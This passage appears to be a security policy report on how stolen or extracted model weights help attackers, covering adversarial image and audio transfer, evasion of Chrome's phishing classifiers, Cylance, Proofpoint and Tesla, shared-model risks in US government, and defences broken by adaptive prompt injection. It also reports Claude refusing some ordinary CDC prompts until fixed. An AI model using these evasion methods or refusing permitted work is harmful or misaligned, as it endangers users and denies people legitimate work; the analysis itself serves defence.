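Stolen weights may add little to what public encoders already provide if an attacker only wants a model to misdescribe pictures. They are much more useful when the picture has to make an agent take a specific action, such as forwarding a mailbox. Bailey and colleagues (2023) built pictures that controlled an open model's output this precisely, but they failed when they tried to make such pictures transfer to other models by building them on two models at once.

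### Filters that clean pictures, and models hardened against attack

An operator can put a cleaning step, called a purifier, in front of an image model to try to remove an attacker's changes. The purifier may blur the picture slightly, compress it as a JPEG, or redraw it with a generative model. If $g$ is the purifier and $f$ is the image model, the system calculates $f(g(x))$ for an input picture $x$.

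Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, tested eight purifiers in front of one standard image classifier. They changed each pixel by at most 1.6% of the brightness range. First they attacked the classifier alone and ran the resulting pictures through each purifier. Then they made new pictures by attacking the same classifier with a ninth purifier in front of it, a fast one that redraws the image.

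| Purifier in the target system | Attack built on the classifier alone | Attack built through the ninth purifier |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | 31% | 94% |
| JPEG compression | 19% | 82% |
| SSNI (redraws the picture) | 6% | 91% |
| DiffPure (redraws the picture) | 6% | 64% |
| ContrastDiff (redraws the picture) | 5% | 58% |

Across all eight purifiers, the attack's average success rate rose from 16% to 79%. The paper's average of 80.4% also includes the classifier with no purifier. The attacker in this experiment was in much the same position as a thief who has the model but not the filters around it. The thief could use a public purifier that works in a broadly similar way instead of stealing the real one.

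The attack's success depends heavily on the choice of stand-in. When Wang and colleagues built the attack using a simple blur as the stand-in, it beat DiffPure only 7% of the time and JPEG compression 36% of the time. They explain this by measuring which parts of a picture each purifier leaves sensitive to small changes. A blur leaves many such parts, and a stronger purifier removes most of the changes an attacker made there. The strong purifiers leave fewer sensitive parts, and these are largely the same from one strong purifier to another.

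An operator can also harden the encoder by training it on adversarial pictures. Wang and colleagues tested this on LLaVA, an open multimodal model, by swapping its encoder while keeping its connector and language model fixed. Pictures built on ordinary CLIP made the model answer 35% of questions wrongly when it used CLIP. The same pictures succeeded at most 0.6% of the time when the model used any of three hardened encoders. But pictures built on one hardened encoder succeeded 6% to 12% of the time on the other two, close to their 13% to 14% success rate on the encoder they were built on.

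Hardening therefore helps against both kinds of adversarial image, but much more against those built on ordinary CLIP. Keeping the hardened encoder secret adds little protection if the attacker can download a similar public one, because stealing the exact encoder gains the attacker only a few more percentage points.

In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) found a related effect in image classifiers. They trained 36 types of classifier on adversarial images and compared some of them with ordinary versions, both as targets and as surrogates.

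| Attack built on | Accuracy of hardened targets | Accuracy of ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Hardened models | 13% | 27% |
| Ordinary models | 48% | 33% |

*Lower accuracy means a more successful attack.*

Hardened models were better surrogates for attacking both kinds of target. So a developer that hardens its model may make a stolen copy more useful for attacking other companies' models, although the copy itself is harder to attack.

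The size of this effect is less certain than its direction. Awad and colleagues allowed changes of up to 6% of the brightness range, and Wang and colleagues argue that changes this large can inflate transfer rates by damaging the picture. Their best attack from one ordinary classifier to others succeeded 72% of the time with 6% changes, but only 14% with 1.6% changes. When the goal was one particular wrong label, it succeeded only 12% of the time, even with 6% changes. This criticism applies less to O-Attack, because damage alone would not make a model describe the sheep in another picture.

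### Attacks on speech

Whisper is the easiest speech model for attackers to study because OpenAI published its weights. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina and colleagues (2024) used those weights to make a short sound that, when played before speech, usually makes the model treat the recording as finished and return an empty transcript. The same sound works on many recordings, so the attacker doesn't need to know in advance what the speaker will say. In later work, members of the group used a similar sound to make Whisper translate speech when its user had asked for a transcript.

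The TransferBreaker experiments showed that noise built on public versions of Whisper also ruined the transcripts of fine-tuned versions. Muting a model and ruining its transcript are crude goals, comparable to making an image model misdescribe a picture. Replacing one name with another in a transcript requires more precise control of the output, and success at muting is little evidence that such control would transfer.

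Crude attacks can still do harm. An agency that records thousands of calls may transcribe them by machine and have people read only the transcripts that contain certain words. An empty or garbled transcript contains none of these words, so nobody would listen to the call unless the agency checked for failed transcriptions. Software can do this easily by comparing the length of a recording with the number of words in its transcript. A wrong but fluent transcript would be much harder to catch.

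Recordings also reach language models that accept speech directly. Bagdasaryan and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker can hide instructions for a multimodal model in pictures and sounds, a form of indirect prompt injection. Their attack used the weights of open models. Speech-accepting models that shared Whisper's encoder would have that part in common, but Schaeffer and colleagues' jailbreak pictures did not transfer even between models with the same encoder. Sounds that carry precise instructions may also fail to transfer.

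### From a file to a camera

Nie and colleagues sent their altered pictures to the models as files, so every pixel arrived as they had set it. An attacker has similar control over a photograph in a supplier's proposal or one posted online for an intelligence service to collect. Websites often shrink and compress pictures, but the JPEG results suggest that an attacker who allows for this can overcome it.

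The US military's Maven programme uses image models to find objects such as vehicles in pictures from drones and satellites. These pictures are different because the owner of a lorry can paint or cover it, but cannot edit the file that a drone sends back. The camera's angle and distance, the light and the weather also affect how the lorry appears.

Distance alone can remove a fine pattern from a camera's image. An attacker might paint a chequerboard of squares slightly lighter and slightly darker than the original colour. Close up, each square fills one pixel. From twice as far away, each pixel covers two lighter and two darker squares, which average to the original colour, so the pattern disappears. A pattern made of much larger patches would survive, but people could also see it.

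Attackers deal with changing conditions by searching for one pattern that works in many of them:

$$\delta^{*} = \arg\max_{\delta} \; \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\log p_\theta\big(y^{*} \mid t(x+\delta)\big)\right].$$

Here $\delta$ is the pattern, $t$ is a random combination of conditions such as distance, angle and light, and $\mathbb{E}_t$ is the average over those combinations. The rest is the same search as before, for an output $y^*$ from a model with weights $\theta$. Eykholt and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, used this general approach to design black and white stickers that made a classifier misread a stop sign in most frames filmed from a moving car. The researchers had white-box access to that classifier, and the car filmed a flat sign from a short distance. A satellite, by contrast, photographs a lorry from hundreds of kilometres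 away, and the lorry may fill only a few pixels.

Stolen weights would be especially useful for such an attack because painting a fleet of lorries takes time and is hard to undo, and the attacker may never learn whether it worked. With a copy of the model, the attacker could photograph one painted lorry from their own drone and test the pictures privately before painting the rest. They would still have to guess which sensors the other side uses and how its software prepares the images. A radar or infrared sensor would not record the paint's colours.

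Human review is also a strong defence. The pixel changes in these studies are barely visible to people, so an analyst who looked at the picture would still see lorries. The attack can only succeed where software decides which pictures people look at, and agencies use such software because they collect more imagery than their analysts can examine.

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, funded laboratory research on defences against adversarial inputs, and public tools for testing those defences, through its GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception). A later programme, SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), aims to build a red team that can attack AI-enabled battlefield systems under realistic conditions. Such a team could measure how much of the effect of an attack built on a model's exact weights remains after the input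 has passed through sensors, software and analysts.

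## Has anyone attacked a deployed system through an extracted copy?

No public account of stolen or leaked weights describes anyone using a frontier model's stolen weights to attack the deployed original. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because a prompt injection prepared on stolen weights looks like any other, and an operator who caught one could not tell where the attacker had tested it.

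The nearest cases with language models come from researchers who did not steal any weights. Land and Bartolo used a leak to identify tokens that one of Mistral's commercial models might mishandle. Fu and colleagues used published models to develop prompts, which also worked on two similar commercial chatbots.

There are more complete precedents for smaller models. Between 2016 and 2023, researchers extracted or rebuilt models used in a web browser, an antivirus program, an email filter, a car, a phone and several apps. In most of these cases, they also attacked the product itself.

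### Google's phishing filter

The Chrome browser contains a classifier that detects phishing pages, which imitate a bank or another trusted site to collect passwords. The classifier runs on the user's computer, so everyone who installs Chrome gets a copy. Liang, Su and colleagues extracted it in *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* (2016), when Chrome had more than a billion users.

The classifier was of the same simple kind as the three-pixel lorry example. It calculated

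$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}, \qquad s = w_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{2130} w_i v_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of rule $i$ and $v_i$, between 0 and 1, measures how well the page matches that rule. Chrome blocked any page that scored 0.5 or more. The researchers could read the weights directly, but Google had replaced the 1,009 features in the rules with codes that nobody can simply reverse. They recovered 815 of the features by guessing, which took about a day of computer time if one adds up the published timings. They could then read 84.8% of the rules in full, while 6% remained completely unknown.

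Using only this incomplete knowledge, Liang and colleagues made a few changes to each of 100 recent phishing pages and opened them in the latest version of Chrome, which displayed all 100. On one imitation of a bank's login page, six small changes lowered $s$ from 6.6 to −1.0 and the score from 0.9986 to 0.2784. Visitors could not see these changes, although Google's developers had argued that nobody could disguise a phishing page this way and keep it looking like the real site. The paper reports no response from Google.

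Liang and colleagues recommended replacing the rules with a deep neural network. They expected its millions of connections to prevent an attacker who extracted it from working out how a page's contents affected its score. Google later added a neural network that examines a screenshot of the page. Miao, Feng and colleagues, including Liang, extracted that network too in *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* (2023).

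The network was only about three megabytes. Google had distributed it in a compact format that does not support gradients, so the researchers rebuilt it in one that does. The original and the rebuilt version both gave the right answer on all 20 test pages. The 2016 recommendation had overlooked gradients, and an attacker who can calculate them doesn't need to understand what the network has learned.

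Miao and colleagues altered 135 phishing pages that the network had caught, and all 135 then evaded detection. Altering a page took 10.7 minutes on average, on a computer with no graphics processor. To test whether people would notice the changes, the researchers showed altered and unaltered pages to 23 computer science students for five seconds each. The students correctly pointed out an alteration on 34% of the altered pages, but they also reported one on 33% of the unaltered pages.

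The researchers ran this test in a modified copy of Chromium, the open-source version of Chrome, rather than in the live product. Chrome does not run its classifiers on pages hosted on the same computer, so they switched off that exemption. Chrome also checks every address against a list of known phishing sites, so Google can still block a page that fools both classifiers by adding its address to the list.

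The older classifier was still part of Chrome in 2023, and Miao and colleagues found that the 2016 attack still worked on it. After they retrained the newer network on 50 of the pages they had altered, it detected the other 85. They did not build new attacks against the retrained network, though, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would resist an attacker who extracted it too.

### An antivirus program and an email filter

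In July 2019 the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber announced a way to bypass Cylance's antivirus product, which uses a neural network to separate malicious programs from harmless ones. Skylight had analysed the product's engine and model and found that the network relied too heavily on a few details of a file, so an attacker could disguise most known malware without rewriting it.

Estimates of how well this worked differ. Skylight claims, in an account reproduced by the AI Incident Database, that it succeeded with all of the top ten malicious programs of May 2019 and close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public notice about the flaw, gives a reported success rate of about 85% but adds that Cylance achieved only 50% in its own tests. Cylance also disputed Skylight's term "universal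 bypass", according to SC Media.

Loeb (2019) reports in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* that Skylight published its findings on 18 July without first telling Cylance. Three days later, Cylance sent its customers an automatic update that added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when a few features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

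The CERT Coordination Center expected the update to stop Skylight's attack and make similar ones harder to find. But it thought attackers could "almost certainly" still use the remaining features to deceive the model, because neural networks in other fields had proved easy to fool. It also warned that Skylight's way of studying the product would probably work on other security products that use machine learning.

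Researchers copied Proofpoint's email filter without ever having the model itself. Proofpoint put the filter's scores in email headers, the technical lines that travel with each message. According to MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws, anyone who collected these scores could train a copycat model and use it to write emails that score better. According to AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, the researchers used their copy to get malicious emails past the live filter. Neither source gives a success rate.

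INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw as low severity, at 3.7 out of 10, in *CVE-2019-20634* (2020). NIST, the US standards institute, links to a page about it on Proofpoint's website. As with distillation, the people who copied Proofpoint's system produced only an imitation, but they had the advantage of a numerical score for every email.

### A car, a phone and Android apps

*Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes the closest match to a theft. Researchers at Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese technology company Tencent, gained full control of the driver-assistance computer in a Tesla Model S. The computer's software was unencrypted and included the neural networks that interpret the camera images.

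The lab used this access to take control of the steering with a gamepad, which was ordinary hacking and involved no adversarial input. It also studied the networks to design two inputs for the cameras. An image made the car turn on its windscreen wipers in dry weather, and a set of stickers on the road led the car into the oncoming lane. Neither of these attacks requires breaking into the target car, so, as with stolen weights, someone can study one copy and then attack others from outside.

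Tesla said it had fixed the main vulnerability behind the steering attack in 2017 and updated the software again in 2018, both before the lab reported the research. It dismissed the other two attacks as unrealistic, saying that the wiper image had appeared on a television directly in front of the windscreen and that a driver can override the car at any time by steering or braking. Tesla mentioned no change to the networks in its replies on the wipers and the lanes. The company acknowledged that the report had taken "an extraordinary amount of time, effort, and skill", as quoted in InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane*.

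Apple's NeuralHash shows how much an attack's success can depend on the parts of a system that the attacker doesn't have. NeuralHash is a neural network that turns a picture into a short code, called a hash, which stays the same when someone resizes or slightly edits the picture. In August 2021 Apple announced that it would use these hashes to recognise known images of child sexual abuse before users uploaded them to iCloud. A developer then found a version of the network in an existing iPhone software release and rebuilt it, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021).

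Within hours of the developer's announcement, someone else produced two different pictures with the same code, according to a Motherboard article quoted in *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021). An attacker might use such a match to make an innocent picture look like a forbidden one. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021) later examined the network more thoroughly and found that an attacker could manipulate its codes.

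Nobody in these accounts attacked the planned system, which was not yet in service. Apple said that the extracted network was a generic version and not the final one. 9to5Mac pointed out that to cause a false match, an attacker would also have needed a code from Apple's database of known images, which outsiders could not see. According to the computer vision company Roboflow, Apple also planned to check every match with a second, independent network on its own servers and then have a person look at it. Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* therefore concludes that the matching pictures changed little.

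Phone apps often contain their own models too. *Smart App Attack* (2022) attacked models in three real Android apps, which identify skin cancer, traffic signs and banknotes. The attack worked across different pre-trained models, datasets and ways of adapting a model to its task. An earlier paper, *Robustness of on-device Models* (2021), studied adversarial attacks on models in Android apps.

### How close the copies were

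| Product | What the researchers had | Effect on the product | Time | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome's rule-based filter (2016) | The model itself, with 85% of its rules readable | All 100 pages passed | About a day to recover the rules | None reported |
| Chrome's image classifier (2023) | The model itself, rebuilt to allow gradients | All 135 pages passed, in a modified browser | 10.7 minutes per page | None reported |
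| Cylance antivirus (2019) | The model itself, in the installed product | 50% to 90% of malware passed | – | Update after three days |
| Proofpoint email filter (2019) | An imitation trained on the filter's scores | Malicious emails passed | – | A page about the flaw |
| Tesla driver assistance (2019) | The software from one car | Wipers started; the car changed to the oncoming lane | – | Called both situations unrealistic |
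| Apple NeuralHash (2021) | An early version, rebuilt from phone software | Not tested; system not yet in service | Hours to produce a match | Final version differs; more checks follow |
| Three Android apps (2022) | Models in the apps | Attack demonstrated on all three | – | – |

*A dash means that the time or response is not known.*

Most of these researchers had the model itself, and every team that tried to attack the product reported success. But researchers rarely publish failed attempts, and they probably choose products that look easy to attack, so the table can't show how often an extracted copy leads to a working attack. All the attackers were researchers. Tesla said it had never seen a customer affected by anything in the lab's report, and none of the accounts of the other products describes a criminal using the same method.

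### What carries over to large language models

The main lesson for stolen weights is that a copy doesn't have to be perfect. Liang and colleagues succeeded without knowing all of Chrome's rules, and the people who imitated Proofpoint's model succeeded without any part of the original. Similarly, in the tests on fine-tuned models, attacks built on the base model still worked. One working attack also threatens everyone who uses the same version of a model, whether it runs in a billion browsers or behind a chatbot.

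Cylance's update quickly stopped one attack but didn't remove the underlying weakness, and the first Chrome attack still worked seven years later. If a language model's developer blocked a few known jailbreaks after a theft, it would be in a similar position to Cylance, because the thief could keep searching the stolen copy for others.

Other conditions were also much more favourable to these researchers than they would be to someone who stole a frontier model. Anyone could install Chrome or buy a Tesla, so the researchers did not need to break into a company's servers. They also got much of the system around the model. Chrome included the software that shrinks each screenshot and the score at which it blocks a page, so Liang and colleagues could test their pages privately on the product itself. A thief who has only a language model's weights cannot privately test attacks on the complete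 system behind a ministry's assistant.

A classifier is also an easier target than a language model. Chrome's filters always give the same page the same score, so a page that passes once will pass for every user until Google changes the model. An injection that works once on a language model may fail the next time. The phisher also controls the whole page and only has to get its score below a threshold, which is much simpler than making an agent take a particular action.

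The speed of the attack on Chrome's image classifier is also weak evidence about language models, because that classifier is tiny and takes pixels as input instead of text. Adversarial images for multimodal models are a closer comparison.

Updates favour the defender more when the model runs on the developer's servers. Chrome regularly downloads new versions of its phishing model, so each update that protects users also gives attackers the new model to study. A developer that keeps its language model on its own servers avoids this, but loses the advantage for any model it installs on customers' machines, because an attacker can get each new version from a customer.

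## What happens when civilian, government and defence users share one model?

When a bank, a ministry and an armed force run the same weights, they share the same weaknesses, as all users of Chrome's phishing filter did. An attacker targeting the armed force can therefore steal the bank's copy if it is less well guarded.

### Commercial models in the US government

By the end of August 2026, more than 1.7 million people had used the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal, which offers Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok for unclassified work, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*.

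The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, has agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle for AI on classified networks. The agreements, which the department announced in *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, cover networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Level 6 holds information classified up to secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI on classified networks* (2026). The number of models may differ from the number of agreements, because companies such as Microsoft and Amazon also host models that others developed.

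Civilian agencies can buy models through the General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's purchasing agency, whose OneGov programme negotiates government-wide deals with software companies. In August 2025 the GSA and Anthropic announced an agreement to supply Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for government, to all three branches. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, describes this agreement and reports that intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024 and that defence contractors had built it into products they sold to the government.

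The dispute began when the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

In August the California court struck down one of the two designations and blocked the government-wide ban. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The law behind the first designation concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law behind the second covers "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.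 The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree. On 18 November the administration urged the court to refuse, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

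### Do government versions have the same weights as public ones?

Suppliers say little about this, and what they do say leaves room for either answer.

| Version | Known government users | Public description |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial Claude | Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (2025) | The general commercial model |
| Claude Gov | Defense Department, from March 2025 | "Dedicated models" for national security |
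| Claude Mythos | NSA and NASA, according to press reports the court cites | The model Anthropic also offers to companies for cyber defence |
| ChatGPT Mil | GenAI.mil | A "custom version of ChatGPT" |
| Grok for Government | GenAI.mil | A military-specific version |
| Gemini for Government | GenAI.mil | A specialised version |

The clearest case of sharing is the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which used the general commercial model. Claude refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The refusals came from model behaviour that suited the public but not a health agency, and no attacker was involved.

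Claude Gov is probably a different model from public Claude. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) describes custom models that refuse less when handling classified information and can use more of the languages important to national security. Those differences suggest extra training, but the announcement doesn't specify which weights it started from. If Anthropic started from public Claude, Claude Gov is a fine-tuned version of it, and many attacks still work after light fine-tuning.

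OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) promises that the department's data will stay in the government environment and will not train OpenAI's public models. This does not rule out shared weights, because two servers can run identical copies of a model without communicating.

Mythos may come closest to a single model with civilian, government and defence users. Anthropic provided it to companies and government partners through a cybersecurity programme called Project Glasswing, and has since extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. It is not publicly known whether they all use the same weights.

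### Ten agencies and one broken model

Security specialists worried about shared weaknesses long before language models. In 2003, Dan Geer and six colleagues argued in *CyberInsecurity* that Microsoft's dominance was a security risk because one flaw in Windows could expose most of the world's computers at once. Specialists call this kind of uniformity a "monoculture", a term from farming, where a single disease can destroy a whole crop of genetically similar plants.

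Suppose ten agencies each depend on a language model, and any one model has a 5% chance that an attacker will find a reliable way to break it this year. If the agencies use ten different models that break independently, the probability that at least one agency fails is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40,$$

and the probability that all ten fail is $0.05^{10}$, or about one in ten trillion. If they share one model, either none of them fails or all of them do.

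| Arrangement | At least one agency fails | All ten fail | Average number that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 5% | 5% | 0.5 |
| Three models, split 4–3–3 | 14% | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| Ten models | 40% | Almost never | 0.5 |

The average number of agencies that fail is the same in every row, so the choice depends on how harm grows with the number of failures. If the agencies can cover for one another, a single failure does little harm, but ten at once would be a disaster. Suppose harm grows with the square of the number of agencies that fail, so that ten failures are a hundred times as bad as one. The average harm is then 5 times that of a single failure with one shared model, and about 0.7 times with ten independent models.

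The opposite is true if a single failure can do all the damage. Suppose all ten agencies can read the same file of informants' names. An attacker who hijacks any one of the ten assistants gets the file, so the attacker has a 40% chance of success if the agencies use ten different models and only a 5% chance if they share one.

The example also assumes that the 5% stays fixed. An attacker has more reason to steal and study a model that ten agencies use, and the agencies have more reason to test it.

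### Why agencies may choose the same model anyway

A monoculture can do harm even when nobody attacks it. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, consider two firms that each hire one person, in random order, from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own staff or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. Under two conditions, there is always some algorithm that each firm would rationally choose whatever the other did, even though both would hire better people on average if neither used it.

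The loss falls on the firm that hires second. If it uses the shared ranking, it has to take the candidate in second place, and it inherits whatever mistakes the algorithm made. A ranking by its own staff would give it an independent look at the candidates who are left. The first of the two conditions expresses the value of that independent look:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\pi_1 - \pi_2 \mid \pi_1 \neq \sigma_1\right] > 0.$$

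Here $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the values of the candidates that one ranking puts first and second, and $\sigma_1$ is the value of the candidate that an independent, equally accurate ranking puts first. When the two rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second. The other condition is that a firm does better when the competitor that hires before it uses a less accurate ranking.

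Agencies mostly don't compete for the same candidates, so the theorem does not prove that a shared model makes their work worse. But the incentive is similar. Each agency gains by choosing the best model available and bears none of the risk that its choice creates for everyone else.

Buying separately customised models may not remove that risk. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) summarises an argument by Bommasani and colleagues (2022) that a shared base model's biases spread through the models built on it to every application that uses them. Adversarial weaknesses could spread in the same way. If they do, ten agencies with ten fine-tuned versions of one model would be closer to the first row of the table than to the last.

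### Different models make many of the same mistakes

The ten-model row assumes independence, but the best measurements suggest that language models are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models and counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong.

| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
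|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm, a Stanford leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models agreed more often when they came from the same company, shared an architecture or were more accurate. On Helm, two models from the same company agreed about two percentage points more often than otherwise similar models. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two models of average accuracy. An agency that buys the best models from several companies may therefore get less variety than it expects.

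Different companies may also offer the same model. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

The researchers also simulated the effect on hiring. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview ($0.75^{20} \approx 0.003$). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, so the comparison exaggerates how much of the models' agreement was error.

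*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) generalizes this kind of objection. Any measure of excess agreement depends on how much agreement the researcher expects from independent models, and on which models and questions the comparison includes. For example, most people might choose the same tempting wrong answer to a trick question. Two models that also choose it look correlated compared with random guessing, but perhaps not compared with two people who studied separately.

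Copies of one model aren't perfectly correlated, because models choose their words partly at random, but they come close. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), copies of the same model answered 50 yes-or-no forecasting questions, and their errors had an average correlation of $\rho = 0.68$. The usual formula for the number of independent forecasters that $N$ such copies are worth gives

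$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho} = \frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.68} \approx 1.4.$$

Ten copies trading in a prediction market were right 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% of a single copy working alone.

All these studies measure ordinary mistakes, and two models that confuse the same historical dates may still be vulnerable to different attacks. Gibberish strings and jailbreak images usually fail on other companies' models, so using different models protects agencies well against them. Images altered to make a model misdescribe them, and readable prompt injections that already work on a robust model, often work on other models too, so using different models protects much less against these.

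Suppose that, in the ten-agency example, there is a 2% chance that a common weakness lets one attack work on all ten models, and each model's total chance of breaking is still 5%. The probability that at least one agency fails drops from 40% to 28%, because more of the failures happen together. But the probability that all ten fail rises from one in ten trillion to at least one in fifty.

### Advantages of sharing one model

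Agencies that share a model can share the work of testing it. If test teams from ten agencies together reduced the model's chance of breaking from 5% to 2%, the average number of agencies with a failed model would fall from 0.5 to 0.2, and the chance of all ten failing together would fall from 5% to 2%. If each agency had its own model, each team would have to make the same improvement alone to match that average. The Pentagon and the cloud companies that host Claude already test each new Claude model before using it. They give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its behaviour with that of earlier models and people.

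A shared model is harder to repair than this suggests. According to evidence that the government did not rebut in the California case, nobody can update a Claude model like ordinary software. Anthropic has to train a new model, which goes through the tests again before it replaces the old one. Until then the deployed copy stays as it is, because Anthropic can't alter it. Anthropic also can't see the department's prompts or the risk score that Claude Gov records for each one.

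This separation protects the department's secrets, but it could leave government users exposed for longer. Suppose a jailbreak spreads among public users of a model that the department also runs. The developer sees it in its logs and releases a fix to the public within weeks, but the department's copy stays vulnerable until a new version passes the department's tests. If the attack appeared in the department first, the developer would not know about it unless the department shared the evidence.

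Another reply is that an attack only affects deployments the attacker can reach. If four of the ten agencies in the example run the shared model on closed networks, a working attack affects only the other six.

But intelligence agencies deliberately collect documents, messages and pictures from their opponents, and may load them onto classified networks. The Department of War says it wants AI on these networks to "streamline data synthesis", which could include this material. Federal News Network reported in May that it was unclear how the department would use the new tools, so it is also unclear how much protection the networks give.

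### Using several models on purpose

The Pentagon wants to offer several models, though mainly for other reasons. The Department of War says it wants to prevent "AI vendor lock", or dependence on one supplier. A defence official quoted in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) preferred Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for working with text, and wanted people to be able to choose.

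Even when people can choose among several models, most may choose the same one for a given task. If most people in the department share that official's preferences, nearly all its searches will go through Gemini and nearly all its summaries through ChatGPT. An attacker who wants to corrupt the summaries would then need only ChatGPT's weights. To limit simultaneous failures, the department would have to divide each kind of work among several models.

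Several models can also check one another. Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* says that users can get "a first, second and third opinion". Suppose an agency's software lets an assistant change a record only if a second model approves, and 5% of injections fool each model. If the two models failed independently, only 0.25% of injections would fool both ($0.05 \times 0.05$). But if 60% of the injections that fool the first model also fool the second, 3% would get through, and the second model would stop only 40% of the injections that fool the first. If either model could instead change the record alone, the second would give the attacker another way in.

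Adding a model takes a long time. Work on a version of ChatGPT for the department's sensitive data began in February 2026. An OpenAI official expected it to be ready in early July, Nextgov reports, but staff got it at the end of August. Each further model needs its own approval, tests and staff training. It also adds another company whose weights a thief could steal, although a theft from any one company would expose fewer users.

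The second-best model may also be much easier to attack. Suppose ten agencies all used Claude Opus 4.5 and five of them moved to Gemini 2.5 Pro. At the rates from the Gray Swan injection competition, the average success rate per attempt across the ten agencies would rise from 0.5% to 4.5%. Using both models would probably make the agencies less safe, unless simultaneous failures were much worse than separate ones.

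Agencies can sometimes use different models without giving up accuracy. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites a finding by Black and colleagues that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases. The paper studies how far developers can train accurate models that rarely make the same mistake. A model that is equally accurate on ordinary questions may still be easier to attack, so an agency would have to test both its accuracy and its resistance to attack.

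A second approved model could help most after a theft, when an agency needs to stop using the stolen one. Trump's order of February 2026 forced many agencies to drop Claude at the same time, which gives some idea of how long this takes. The GSA immediately suspended all Anthropic models on its shared AI platform, and the Treasury removed Claude from its systems within about a week. The Department of Health and Human Services told staff to work out what depended on Claude and look for alternatives. The Pentagon, where contractors had built Claude into other products, gave its offices 180 days to remove it.

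Before relying on a second model as a backup, an agency would need to know what that model is built on and how many attacks on the first model also work on it. The best backup might be a slightly less accurate model that resists most of those attacks.

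## Which defences still work when the attacker has the model?

A defence still works after an attacker steals a model's weights only if it doesn't depend on the model. Some defences depend on the model behaving well, for example by ignoring instructions in a letter it reads. Others depend on a secret the attacker doesn't have, such as a private filter. A few limit what the surrounding software will do, whatever the model writes.

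### Relying on the model to behave

Most of the 12 defences broken in *The Attacker Moves Second* rely on the behaviour of a model, either the one under attack or a second one that screens its inputs. Two of them only change the prompt. Spotlighting marks where each piece of text came from, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. Fixed attacks on agents in AgentDojo's simulated workplaces succeeded against these two defences as little as 1% of the time, while attacks adapted to the defences succeeded more than 95% of the time.

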